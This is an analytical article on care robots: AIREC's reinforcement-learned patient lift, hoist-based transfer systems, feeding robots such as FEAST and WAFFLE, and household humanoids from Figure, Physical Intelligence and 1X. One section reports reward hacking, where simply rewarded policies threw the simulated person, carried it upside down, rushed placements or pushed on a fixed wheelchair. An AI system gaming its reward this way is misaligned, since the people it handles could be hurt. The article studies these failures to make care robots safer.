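*Into My Arms*, a joint project led by the University of Edinburgh and Waseda University in Tokyo, aims to lift a person without a carer's help. Its robot, AIREC, has a humanoid upper body on a mobile base, with 35 joints and directions of movement to control. Miller and colleagues trained its policy by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. The simulated person was a jointed figure made of spheres and cylinders, 155 cm tall and weighing between 11 and 33 kg. They ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once on a single graphics card, and the policy became competent in about an hour.

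A robot that moves 35 joints at random will almost never put someone in a wheelchair, so the researchers added three things to the reward to guide it.

The designers marked eight keypoints on the robot, including its chest, forearms and hands, and five on the person: the shoulders, thighs and waist. To make the carry more comfortable, they paired each robot keypoint with one on the person, for example one hand with the left shoulder and the other with the left thigh. The robot's reward increases as the distances between paired points shrink, and the policy also receives these distances as input.

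Each point on the person has a suggested path of 100 waypoints from the bed to the chair. The robot earns reward for bringing the person close to the next waypoint and for passing the waypoints in order. Coming within 25 cm of a waypoint is enough, so the path is only a rough guide. In training, the policy followed it closely at first and later departed from it.

**A gate.** The path reward counts only while the robot keeps hold of the person, or at least stays close. The computer multiplies it by

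σ = 1 / (1 + e^((*d* − *d*₀)/*k*))

where *d* is the largest distance among the pairs for the hands and forearms, *d*₀ is 0.3 metres, and *k* sets how abruptly the gate closes. If all those distances are well under 30 cm, σ is close to 1 and the robot earns nearly the full reward for moving the person along the path. At 30 cm it earns half. If *k* were 5 cm, it would earn 88% at 20 cm and only 2% at 50 cm. Because *d* is the largest distance, a single hand drifting away is enough to close the gate.

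The gate measures closeness rather than support, so a hand hovering beside the thigh scores as well as one holding it up. It also shapes behaviour only during training, so it doesn't prevent the robot from letting go once the policy is in use. No term in the published reward measures how hard the robot presses on the person's ribs or skin.

### What the simpler reward produced

For comparison, Miller and colleagues trained the robot without these additions. It earned reward for bringing its hands close to the person and for bringing the person close to the wheelchair, which is how many earlier systems worked. They repeated the training five times with different random starting values. When the wheelchair was far away, behind an obstacle, the five policies did the following:

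- One carried the human model upside down by the ankles.
- Two threw it into the air, over the robot's head and behind it.
- One came closer to succeeding but flipped the model through a full turn.
- One completed the transfer.

When the wheelchair was nearer, the robot typically threw the model, dropped it into the other hand, or lifted it by the head or one thigh. With all three additions, the policies carried the model in much the same way in every run.

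Nothing had malfunctioned in the failed runs. The designers wanted the robot to carry a person gently to a chair, but they scored it with a number that rises as the distance to the chair falls. Throwing the person closes that distance quickly, and the score doesn't depend on whether the person is upside down. Researchers call it reward hacking when training produces a high-scoring behaviour that the designers didn't want.

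The researchers removed the additions one at a time only in a simpler task, in which the robot moved a large ball from a table into a raised box:

| Reward | What the robot did with the ball |
|---|---|
| Simple reward | Pushed it with one hand and never lifted it |
| With keypoint distances | Lifted it with both arms, then threw it |
| With the gate as well | Carried it, but got stuck against the box |
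| With the path as well | Carried it up and over the side into the box |

The gate stopped the throwing here, and probably did so with the human model too, although the comparison for people changed everything at once.

An early version of the improved reward gave the robot points at every step for how precisely the person was placed in the chair. The robot rushed, because placing the person sooner earned points for longer. Suppose a run lasts 300 steps. A careful placement that earns 1 point a step for the last 60 steps earns 60 points, but a sloppy one that earns 0.6 points a step for the last 180 earns 108. The researchers fixed this by rewarding only improvements in precision. If *u*ₜ is the precision score at step *t*, the rewards *u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁ add up to the final score minus the starting score, however long the person has been in the chair. The careful placement now earns 1 point and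 the sloppy one 0.6.

Another loophole was that the simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor. Some policies pushed hard against it while placing the person, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. To prevent this, the researchers enlarged the wheelchair's invisible outline in the simulation, which taught the robot to stay clear of the chair.

In each case, the researchers noticed the problem and changed the reward or the simulation. A simulated person flying over the robot's head is easy to notice, but a policy that holds on by squeezing the chest too hard could look fine on video, and the simulated person can't report pain.

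### Pushes in simulation, replays on the robot

A care recipient may have a spasm or a tremor during the lift. To imitate this, Miller and colleagues applied random forces of 300 to 500 N to the simulated person's chest, with a 10% chance at each step. A policy trained with these pushes still completed the transfer. It also learned a tighter hold, with the left hand wrapped over the person's shoulder and the body closer to the robot's chest. In other simulated tests, policies worked with masses from 11 to 33 kg and completed most transfers of people between 115 and 180 cm tall.

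The pushes may have been very short, and so less violent than they sound. If each lasted one step of the policy, a thirtieth of a second, a 400 N push would change the speed of a 22 kg body by about 0.6 metres a second. A frightened person who braces both arms against the robot could keep pushing for three seconds, which is much longer. The policy's training had also included this kind of push, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar movements. The tighter hold helps prevent a fall but might bruise someone frail.

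The masses were also unrealistically low for adults. Even the heaviest, 33 kg, would be extremely light for someone 155 cm tall. The researchers went no higher because the real robot can't carry more than about 35 kg.

The researchers recorded the policy's movements in simulation and replayed them open loop on the real robot, AIREC, at a third of the original speed, because the real motors responded differently from the simulated ones. The policy itself did not run on the robot. A 155 cm, 15 kg mannequin in jeans and a jumper lay on a hospital bed with its wrists and knees loosely tied together. AIREC lifted it, carried it to a wheelchair in either of two positions, and put it down. According to the paper, this is the first such transfer of a medical mannequin by a humanoid without human help during the movement.

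The demonstration improves on ROBEAR in one respect, since no carer lifted the legs. But the same replay sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or successes. The bed, chair and mannequin had to be where the simulation had placed them. If the mannequin had kicked, the robot would have continued the recorded movement. The policy's learned responses to pushes therefore remain untested on hardware, and the researchers acknowledge that the demonstration isn't a full closed-loop test.

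The robot's own safety stops also caused trouble. AIREC halts if its balance point leaves a 12 by 12 cm square, or if a joint exceeds its limits for torque (turning force) or position error. The joint stops occurred frequently while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the chair, when a stop would leave a person hanging over the seat. The researchers could not get rid of them.

A remote operator might not be able to stop a slip either. When an expert tried to do the lift by moving a puppet whose motions the robot copied, the mannequin slipped faster than the expert could react.

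### Stronger motors and a missing certificate

Miller and colleagues name two barriers to lifting a real person, one of which is strength. They calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre in front of the robot would require about 375 newton metres (Nm) of torque from each shoulder, while AIREC's motors are rated for 220 Nm. The calculation includes 25 kg for the robot's arm: (50 + 25) kg × 10 m/s² × 0.5 m = 375 Nm. This seems to assume that each arm carries the person's full weight. If the two arms shared the weight equally, each shoulder would need about 250 Nm, which is still too much for AIREC. For a 90 kg person, each shoulder would need 350 Nm even with the weight shared equally.

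The paper reasonably treats this as an engineering problem, since stronger motors exist. But a robot shoulder strong enough to hold up a heavy adult could also crush one, and the stronger motors would add weight, moving the design back towards the size problems ROBEAR had.

The researchers consider safety the more fundamental barrier. A typical neural network comes without a certificate, which is a proof that a small change in what the robot senses can't lead to a dangerous movement. If a blanket hides part of the thigh, the robot's estimate of the thigh's position may shift by 4 cm. The policy will probably respond sensibly, but nobody can currently show that it always will. Methods that plan with an explicit model of the body can offer guarantees, but only if the model is accurate. The MIT work on dressing needed strong assumptions about how one arm moves, and a whole body in the robot's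 arms is harder to predict. Miller and colleagues suggest combining learning with such methods, and they want touch sensors over the robot's whole body and limits on its force before anyone tries the lift with people.

### Leaving the weight to a hoist

A robot can also help with a transfer without carrying anyone. Benallegue and colleagues, from research institutes in Japan and France and the company Kawasaki Heavy Industries, built the RHP Friends system to do this. Its 54 kg humanoid robot pushes the Hug L1-01, a commercial transfer device that can support a person of up to 100 kg. The person leans forward onto the device, which raises them with a single motor. The robot then steers the device to the wheelchair, where it lowers the person.

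Engineers specified most of this behaviour by hand, including the waypoints and the force needed to push the loaded device, which they measured with various people. The person on the device blocks most of the robot's view, so the robot works out where it is by tracking the bed with a wide-angle camera. The planned route keeps sideways acceleration low, and an extra handrail keeps the robot's arms away from the person's face. A remote operator can take over for unusual jobs, such as resetting a circuit breaker.

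The team showed the transfer three times a day at a robot exhibition in Tokyo in 2023 and reported that it ran reliably after some early trouble with the wireless connection. The robot sent its camera images to a separate computer, and the phones of up to 200 spectators may have disturbed the signal. A dozen or so successful demonstrations with cooperative people are weak evidence about accidents. However, the design changes the consequence of a failure. If the connection drops, the robot can stand still while the device keeps holding the person. They may be uncomfortable and unable to get off, but they don't depend on the robot's arms to keep them from falling.

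Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a robot an even smaller role in *CART-MPC*. They fitted motors and sensors to a sling hoist and mounted a light robot arm on a powered wheelchair. The arm can lift only 5.2 kg, so its job is to hook the sling's four straps onto the hoist's bar. The arm and the bar take turns moving. Before each move, the system compares possible movements using a learned model of how the strap will bend, then chooses the one that should bring the strap closest to being wound around the hook. Another neural network estimates the degree of winding from camera images.

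In 650 simulated trials, the system fastened a single strap on the first attempt 82% of the time. With up to three attempts per strap, it fastened all four straps 78% of the time. Every fully fastened sling then held the simulated person for the required five seconds. On a real hoist with a mannequin, the system fastened a single strap in 62% of 50 trials, each starting with the strap already in the gripper.

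Retries helped less in the simulation than they would if every attempt were independent. With an 82% success rate and three independent tries per strap, the robot would fasten all four straps 98% of the time, but it did so in only 78% of simulated trials. Failures evidently cluster, for instance with stiff slings, where the robot fastened all four straps in only 44% of trials. Retries would probably also help less on the real hoist than a calculation assuming independence suggests.

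Most of these are task failures, in which a strap falls off the hook while the person is still lying on the bed and a carer has to finish the job. The danger is a strap that looks secure but isn't. Ye and colleagues report that their estimate of the winding is sometimes too high when the strap is very close to the hook but not yet on it. The MHRA alert also lists wrongly seated loops among the causes of death when human carers do the lifting. Before such a system lifted anyone, each strap would need a separate check, perhaps by a carer or by a sensor that measures whether the strap bears load.

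The system also assumes that the sling is already under the person and that the person stays passive. Hoists operated by people have similar limits. The FDA's *Patient Lifts* advises carers to make sure the patient isn't restless or agitated, which would exclude the woman with dementia when she grabs the carer's wrist.

### A general humanoid or a special-purpose machine

Miller and colleagues accept that hoists and specialised devices have a place, but give two reasons for developing a humanoid that can lift. A single robot could do many care tasks, so improvements in sensing and control would carry over between tasks, and each task wouldn't need new hardware. It could also accompany someone to places without a hoist, such as rough ground or an aircraft cabin.

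Ye and colleagues point out that sling hoists are awkward and slow to use, and that ceiling lifts are expensive and require permanent changes to the building. Most devices protect the carer's back but need a carer beside them, so someone who relies on them can't get up when no carer is free. A robot that could do the whole transfer safely would give that person more control over their day.

The case for sharing hardware and software seems weaker when it comes to safety. A good record at other tasks doesn't show that a robot can hold a person safely. A general robot also has many more ways of moving than a hoist, and each might go wrong during the lift.

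Hoists set a demanding safety standard for robots, even though accidents happen. Suppose carers in the UK hoist 14,000 people out of bed and back each day, which is probably an underestimate. That makes about 10 million lifts a year, so two reported deaths in a year would mean one death per 5 million lifts. By the rule of three, a robot would have to complete about 15 million lifts without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse, and no trial will be that large. For a hoist, engineers can get some of the missing evidence by hanging a test weight from it and inspecting its hooks and straps, because the same parts behave in nearly the same way under the same load. A load test on AIREC would show that its motors can hold the weight, but not how its policy will respond when the person twists.

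In ordinary bedrooms, it is more promising to have a proven device carry the person while the robot does the rest of the work. A humanoid could still be useful, as RHP Friends demonstrates, because the robot that pushes the lift could also do other jobs. AIREC's approach is easier to justify where no lift fits, as in an aircraft cabin. The alternative there is often two people lifting by hand, and a fair comparison would count both their injuries and the falls of the people they carry.

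## Feeding people in their own homes

Feeding robots lift food rather than people, and their most common failure is not picking up the food. This is partly why researchers have been able to test them in ordinary homes. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a deployment by the University of Washington, and *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Cornell University. Each lasted five days, with researchers present at the meals.

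The people who ate with these robots needed help because of conditions such as spinal cord injury or multiple sclerosis, but they could watch the arm, give it instructions and stop it. Much of the safety of both systems comes from the users' ability to do these things.

### One bite, stage by stage

With the Washington robot, the eater chooses each bite by tapping a piece of food on a camera image. FEAST, the Cornell system, chooses the next piece itself, using a list of the foods on the plate and the eater's preferred order. Neither robot can tell whether a sauce contains nuts, so preventing an allergic reaction depends on whoever fills the plate.

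Next, the fork picks up the food. A piece that is too large can choke the eater, and both systems rely on a person to cut up anything firm. In one Washington meal, the software twice marked two pieces as one. The fork went between them and missed, but it could have brought both to the eater's mouth at once. The arm may also drop food on the way to the mouth. The robots' cameras and force sensors don't measure temperature, and someone with a spinal injury may be unable to feel a hot potato on their thigh or brush it off.

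The robot has to bring the fork to the mouth when the person isn't swallowing or coughing. The fork can hit an eye, and a spasm can throw the person's head against it. It can also injure the person if the robot pulls it out while their teeth are closed.

A person may start choking only after the robot has withdrawn the fork. FEAST's force sensor detects when the eater has taken the food, but not whether they have swallowed it. By default, the robot goes to get another bite after ten seconds without instructions, although it waits for an open mouth before approaching the face again.

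### What went wrong with the Washington robot

Six people, aged 42 to 62, each ate a meal of their choice in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. Trained models identified the food and the face in the camera images. The arm moved along planned paths and speared nearly every bite with the same fixed motion. Much less of its behaviour was therefore learned than with the dressing robots or AIREC.

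The robot picked up food on 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%, though the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) reports around 80%. Apart from missed food, there were 71 problems. The eaters fixed 47 through the app, and researchers stepped in for the other 24. One man solved 22 of his 25 problems, but most of those were pop-ups and browser tabs on his phone. Another eater could solve only 2 of 12, because the rest involved a misaligned fork, lost connections or crashed software.

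A few of the problems could have hurt someone. During one meal, the arm began a very large movement on its way to the food. A researcher pressed the emergency stop button, but the press didn't register, so a second researcher had to shut down the software. At the next meal, the arm made a similar movement, and the robot stopped at once when the eater pressed the button. The team then replaced the button's worn adapter and made the robot reject plans with very large joint rotations. At the meal after that, the new limit ruled out the only path the robot could find in time, so a researcher had to raise the limit.

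The robot also had a watchdog program that checked 60 times a second whether the stop button was connected. Apparently a worn adapter could pass that check.

In another case, a man pressed "back" by mistake while the fork was at his mouth. The arm withdrew, but on an automatic setting the robot then detected his face and moved the fork straight back toward his mouth. He was unharmed, and the team fixed the bug before the next meal. If he had pressed "back" because he was coughing, the fork would have returned while he might still have been coughing.

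The arm stopped if it met more than 1 newton (N) of force while approaching the mouth, or more than 4 N during most other movements, compared with 35 N for the Sheffield dressing robot. The limits can be this low because the fork carries almost no weight and stops in front of the mouth, where the eater leans in to take the food. Someone who can lean in can usually also lean back, so stopping the arm in place is fairly safe.

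Jonathan Ko, who has quadriplegia and co-wrote the paper, then used the robot at home for ten meals. It brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself at only six of those meals. Reflections from his forehead interfered with the face detection until a caregiver put a cap on him. In some lighting, he didn't want the arm to approach on its own because it might come near his eyes, so he steered it himself. This took many small commands until he worked out a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth.

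Ko ate while watching television and while a caregiver did the laundry, but he couldn't eat while working because he had to pay attention to the robot. An occupational therapist judged that he had moved from "dependent" at meals to "supervision", which means a caregiver stays on standby.

### How FEAST limits its language model

Jenamani and colleagues began by interviewing 21 people who need help with eating, including two co-authors who helped develop FEAST. The interviews produced 46 kinds of request, and FEAST can meet 36 of them. Some requests conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until just before it reached their head, while another had a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, and had to eat slowly.

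FEAST stores every skill as a behaviour tree, a chart of small steps with adjustable settings, so that it can adapt to each person. The settings for picking up a bite include the speed (low, medium or high), how long the robot waits before continuing (5 to 100 seconds) and whether it asks for confirmation. When the eater asks for a change in ordinary words, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o translates the request into new settings. A separate check rejects any value outside the permitted range. The model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat from positions the researchers have tested. GPT-4o then summarises the change for the eater.

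This is a sensible way to use an unreliable model near someone's face, since a misunderstanding can't produce an arbitrary movement. But the check only tests whether a change is allowed, not whether the eater asked for it. For one of the two home users, a woman with multiple sclerosis, the robot had been mistaking her lean towards the straw for a nod and withdrawing too early, so she asked to end each sip by pressing a button. The model also applied the button to food and face-wiping, and she needed five requests to get the combination she wanted. Every wrong setting passed the check. A newer model would probably misread fewer requests, but the check still wouldn't catch those errors.

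The permitted ranges also depend on the researchers' judgement. FEAST originally stopped the fork at least 7 cm from the mouth. At the first evaluation meal, this was too far for the same woman, so the researchers lowered the limit to 6 cm.

Custom gestures give the model more freedom. The eater describes a gesture and records three to five examples of it, plus a similar number of other movements, and the model writes a short program to recognise it. The second home user, who has a spinal cord injury, created a long open-mouth gesture so that talking wouldn't summon the fork. In a separate test, three people without impairments imitated restricted movements. The personalised detectors scored 0.90 on a measure that combines missed gestures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, against 0.63 without personalised settings. That score is probably optimistic, because the researchers seem to have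 measured it on the same examples that they used to build the detectors.

### Six meals in two homes

The two users ate three meals each, alone, in front of the television or with company. One meal was only a protein shake.

| | Washington, on campus | FEAST, at home |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 2 |
| Meals | 6 | 6 |
| Food picked up | 137 of 182 (75%) | 106 of 122 (87%) |
| Bites brought to the mouth successfully | 94% for one person, 100% for the others | 70 of 76 (92%) |
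| Interventions by researchers | 24 | 18 |

The foods and the users differed, so the table doesn't show which robot is better. Eight of FEAST's 18 interventions involved the web interface, and a recurring network fault caused nearly all of these. Another seven involved hardware, including four caused by damage to a marker that the robot used to find the mug. Sometimes the robot failed to deliver a bite, didn't detect the failure, and returned to the plate with the food still on the fork. The users worked around this by telling it to spear an empty spot, and it then brought them the same bite again.

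Most of these were task failures. If nobody was hurt in the 76 deliveries by FEAST or the 137 bites that people ate on campus, the rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of about 1.4% on the rate of harm per bite. At that upper bound, someone who takes 90 bites a day would average more than one harmful bite a day. The small forces suggest that the real risk is far lower.

The two FEAST users had worked with the team since 2022. An occupational therapist who was new to the system also adapted it successfully, with two interventions, in ten scenarios that the therapist devised. This suggests the interface isn't hard to learn, at least for a professional.

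### Placing food inside the mouth

Some people can't lean forward to take a bite, so the robot has to put the fork in their mouth. FEAST does this with *Feel the Bite*, a method that the same Cornell laboratory published in 2024. The camera keeps tracking the head as the fork approaches, even when the fork hides part of the mouth. Once the fork touches the person, the software uses sensor readings to distinguish an accidental touch, a sudden spasm, a deliberate push with the tongue and a bite. The arm reacts differently to each, and it gives way when the person pushes it. In Advanced Science News' *Using machine learning robotic feeding system empowers users with mobility issues*, a co-developer described people controlling a 20-pound robot with just their tongue.

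An earlier paper, *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), also describes a system with a joint that responds to force. The 11 participants rated this system more comfortable and safer than the other in-mouth robots they tried.

The Cornell group tested *Feel the Bite* with 13 people who need help eating, at the laboratory, a medical centre and one home. Advanced Science News reports that the participants consistently stressed how comfortable and safe the system was. Nanavati and colleagues report that the study used two types of food and that each person took between 7 and 13 bites. The total is therefore at most 169 bites, which may include few real spasms or coughs with the fork in the mouth.

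FEAST adds a mechanical safeguard that works even if the software misreads the contact. Its fork is made of soft silicone, and the holder has a weak point that breaks under excessive force, leaving only the fork tip in the mouth. The arm can then no longer push or pull on the person. But someone who can't lift a hand needs another person to take the tip out.

### Predicting when someone wants a bite

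Opening the mouth is an awkward signal during a conversation. Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *WAFFLE*, replaced it with a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone worn against the throat, which together pick up head movements, chewing, swallowing and speech. From each second of data, a small neural network predicts *ŷ*, the number of seconds until the next bite. The rule for the arm is

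move towards the mouth if *ŷ* ≤ τ; stop if *ŷ* > τ

where τ is a threshold that the eater chooses. With τ at 6 seconds, a prediction of 5 moves the arm and a prediction of 8 stops it. If the eater starts talking when the fork is halfway there, the prediction should rise and the arm should wait. A lower τ makes the robot more cautious.

The training data came from 14 people without impairments, with an average age of 26, whom the researchers strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. Six moved the robot by holding down a button. For the other eight, a researcher secretly controlled it while watching for chewing, talking and glances. In a test with 15 more people without impairments, most preferred the method to opening their mouths or getting bites at fixed intervals. Two people with motor impairments then used it at home with the FEAST robot.

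Padmanabha and colleagues judged the model with a score that weights wrongly moving and wrongly stopping equally. That makes sense for convenience, but moving a fork towards someone who is coughing is much worse than making them wait. The training meals presumably contained little serious coughing or choking, so there is little reason to trust the model's predictions during either. A separate rule that stops the arm at any sign of a cough would be safer, even if it caused many false alarms.

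### The feeding robots on sale

Companies have sold simpler feeding machines for decades. *Kiri-Spoon* (Keely, Franco and colleagues, 2025) lists six, of which only Obi and the Neater Eater are still on the market, and neither is widely used. Obi sits on the table and costs about $8,600. It can detect a collision, but it follows motions programmed by hand, so if the eater slumps to one side, the spoon still goes to the old position.

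Nanavati and colleagues suggest that the other products may have failed because their fixed motions led to missed and dropped food and strained necks. But fixed motions have a safety advantage, because the eater knows where the spoon will go.

One person interviewed by Jenamani and colleagues had used an older machine, the Winsford feeder, for more than 20 years. Research deployments have been much shorter. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) reviews the field, and the main home deployments it describes are the two five-day ones. Years of use by Obi's customers could provide better evidence about rare injuries, but only if someone counted the meals as well as the accidents. The FDA's reports on hoists also lack a count of total uses.

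### When the eater can't supervise

In both home systems, the eater decides when the fork approaches, can stop it, and knows what it is likely to do. The care recipient therefore supervises the robot. This suits someone like Ko, who can feel a cough coming before any sensor detects it.

Ko operated the app with a mouth joystick that requires sucking on a straw, which Nanavati and colleagues consider a choking hazard while he is chewing. Another participant used voice control, which didn't work while he was chewing. Someone who is choking can't give a voice command, so the stop control has to work without the mouth.

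The 86-year-old woman with early dementia might have trouble with every part of this role. She may not connect the robot's request to open her mouth with the fork in front of her, or she may open it to speak while she still has food in her cheek. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) notes that feeding systems on the market require the user to trigger each bite, which is hard for people with cognitive disabilities. WAFFLE could remove the need for a signal by using chewing and head movements to predict when to offer a bite. But opening the mouth also shows that a person is willing to eat, and without that signal WAFFLE might bring food to someone who has had enough.

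To use the emergency stop, she would have to recognise the danger and remember the button. She would also need to understand the robot's current settings. The two FEAST users often forgot their settings over several days, although they had helped design the system, and they asked the researchers 20 questions during the six meals. Spoken instructions may not solve this. In a test described by Kashyap and colleagues, 11 older adults controlled an Obi through a language model, and ambiguous commands led to unintended behaviour.

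A carer could supervise instead, but that would remove most of the time saved. In a video that Nanavati and colleagues analysed, a caregiver brought each bite in 1 to 3 seconds and then waited about 15 seconds while the man chewed. At that pace, 24 bites take about seven minutes, whereas one participant in the campus study needed 55 minutes with the robot, including conversation. Feeding someone with dementia by hand is often much slower than in the video, but a carer who has to watch every bite could use that time to feed the person. One carer could watch several residents at once, but would take longer to notice trouble. A remote operator could stop the arm but couldn't clear a blocked airway.

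In elderly care, feeding robots are more promising for people who have weak or shaky arms but a clear mind, such as some people with Parkinson's disease or arthritis, and who have someone close enough to help if they choke. The existing trials are only indirect evidence for this use, because every participant whose age was reported was 62 or younger, and swallowing problems become more common in old age.

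## Household robots and humanoids near the public

A robot that folds towels or makes a bed doesn't have to touch anyone, so it avoids most of the hazards of dressing, lifting and feeding. The main hazard is that it moves around rooms where people live. In the feeding trials, the eater sat facing the arm and could stop it. When a robot makes the bed, the person who lives there may be dozing in a chair or coming up behind the robot with a walker, and probably isn't watching what it does.

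### How Helix turns a request into movement

The Californian company Figure builds humanoids and controls them with a model called Helix. The first version, which Figure's *Helix* describes, was a vision-language-action model in two parts that moved only the upper body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a successor that controls the whole robot and has a third part. Suppose someone asks this robot to carry the bowls to the counter:

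- System 2 takes in the scene and the request and turns them into a list of numbers that represents the goal. In the first version, this part was a vision-language model that had learned from internet data and updated the list seven to nine times a second.
- System 1 combines the list with images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the joints. It produces a target for every joint, from the legs to the fingers, 200 times a second.
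- System 0 turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. It is a fairly small network that learned in simulation to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of human movement. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

The three parts would detect different things if the woman with dementia grabbed the robot's wrist. System 0 receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the body, so it would register her grip only as an unexpected pull. System 1 gets camera images of her hand and can change the movement quickly, but how it does so depends on whether its training contained anything similar. System 2 would have to recognise that she is frightened, or that she has said "let go". If it updates seven times a second, a robot walking at 1.2 metres a second covers 17 cm between updates.

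Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. It also picked single pills out of a medicine box and pushed exactly 5 ml from a syringe. Those skills would be useful in care, although a pill from the wrong compartment could poison someone.

### Three chores in thirty rented homes

Earlier versions of Helix learned from data that Figure had collected where the robots would work. With Helix 2.5, presented on 17 September 2026, Figure tested whether a robot could work without such data. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no training data in them.

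The robot was Figure 03, which is 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg, according to Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. It had to finish a whole chore to succeed. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives Figure's counts:

| Chore | Requirement | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
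| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives the last figure as 9%, although 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing housework and other jobs. Both sets of policies had the same design and the same extra training on each chore, so the comparison is good evidence that the videos made the difference. The robot had already trained on these chores, though not in these homes or with these objects. Figure trained a separate policy for each chore, so the results don't show whether one policy could switch between chores.

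The people present were there to run the trials. Staff threw the objects around the room, and in one video a person holds out the basket for the robot, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). None of the chores required the robot to work around a resident trying to use the bed or the sofa.

The success rates don't measure harm. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) sets out the grading rules, which concern such things as whether a towel's corners lie within an inch of each other. If someone had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure, so the 183 failures with pretraining may include dangerous moments as well as ordinary mistakes, such as leaving toys under the sofa.

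Stefik's question about missing skills also applies to the training videos. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments for every 1,000 hours of video. Contributors can film themselves serving guests in a café, so the collection probably includes some contact with people. But someone filming their own laundry is unlikely to capture a confused parent pulling the sheet back, and the figures on variety don't cover people's reactions.

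Success rates will probably rise quickly. Helix 2.5 needed half as much training on each chore as Helix 02 to reach the same success rate. Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. With each doubling, the models better predicted the robot's next movement in recordings kept out of training. This is promising for housework, but the test measured prediction errors on recorded data, not a robot's errors over a whole run.

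### What 56% means for each step

Most chores consist of many steps, and one failure can spoil the result. If a chore has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole chore succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. For ten steps and an overall rate of 56%,

*p* = 0.56^(1/10) ≈ 0.944

so each step works about 94% of the time. An overall rate of 99% would require 0.99^(1/10) ≈ 0.999, or 99.9% per step. The failure rate per step would have to fall from 5.6% to 0.1%, by a factor of 56.

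The same calculation helps explain the gain from pretraining. An overall success rate of 8.3% corresponds to 78% per step, so raising the per-step rate to 94% was enough to multiply the number of finished chores by almost seven.

Measuring success per item also changes the ranking of the chores. Tidying had the lowest success rate, at 40%, but it involved about 14 toys, which works out to about 94% per toy. Folding four towels had a 62% success rate, which works out to only 89% per towel. The robot seems to have been better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, but tidying gave it more chances to fail.

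Real steps aren't independent, though. A dark room or an awkward bed may make every step harder, much as stiff slings repeatedly made the strap-fastening robot fail. In the extreme case, a robot that always succeeded in 56% of homes and never in the rest would have the same average success rate.

Small risks of injury add up in the same way, even when the robot completes the chore. For example, it could make a bed perfectly but step on someone's foot while doing so. If a robot does ten chores a day, each with ten steps, and one step in 100,000 injures someone, that comes to 36,500 steps a year and about one injury every three years in each home.

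### Robots that fold laundry for customers

Physical Intelligence, which develops models for other firms' robots, reported in February 2026 on a trial with Weave Robotics at a laundry called Sea Breeze Cleaners. The robot ran autonomously 92% of the time, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026).

The 92% is the share of time the robot worked without help, while Figure's 56% is the share of chores finished without help, so the two aren't comparable. In an eight-hour shift, 92% leaves about 38 minutes in which a person has to help, and remote specialists do this. In an account published by Physical Intelligence, its partner says the robots fold laundry for customers in laundromats and homes, and reports better folds, faster work and progress in reducing interventions.

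Physical Intelligence released its next model, π0.7, in April 2026. The company trained it on data from many kinds of robots, from people and from recordings of earlier policies, and says it transfers skills to new robots, rooms and tasks better than its predecessors. In October, the company began letting customers adapt its latest models with their own data and run them over the internet.

A policy that runs on a distant computer can't guide the robot when the connection drops, so the robot needs an onboard system that can bring it to a safe state. When customers retrain the model, an accident-free year in a laundry is only weak evidence that the version used in a nursing home is safe.

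The research group Epoch AI warns against assuming that a robot's skill transfers to new settings unless a demonstration shows it, because most robots in demonstrations were trained for that specific task and place. Epoch AI also estimates that robots usually take three to ten times as long as people, but says a slow household robot can still be valuable if it works while its owner is out. That would also be the safest time. But many care recipients rarely leave home, so their robot would have to share rooms with them or stay in one they aren't using.

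### NEO and its first customers

1X's NEO, a humanoid for private homes, costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It is 168 cm tall, nearly the height of Figure 03, but weighs only 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* explains that artificial tendons move its joints and limit the force it can exert by accident.

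These features should make a bump less harmful, but NEO is still strong. SlashGear also reports that it can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), which takes almost 700 newtons of force. That is about 20 times the pull at which the Sheffield dressing robot paused. Unless NEO's software sets a much lower force limit near people, its arms could hurt someone badly.

The first owners will get a robot that can do only basic chores by itself, and 1X plans to block cooking at the start. The block is crude but sensible, because it keeps the robot away from hot oil whatever its policy has learned. However, people who can no longer cook safely will get no help with meals, at least initially.

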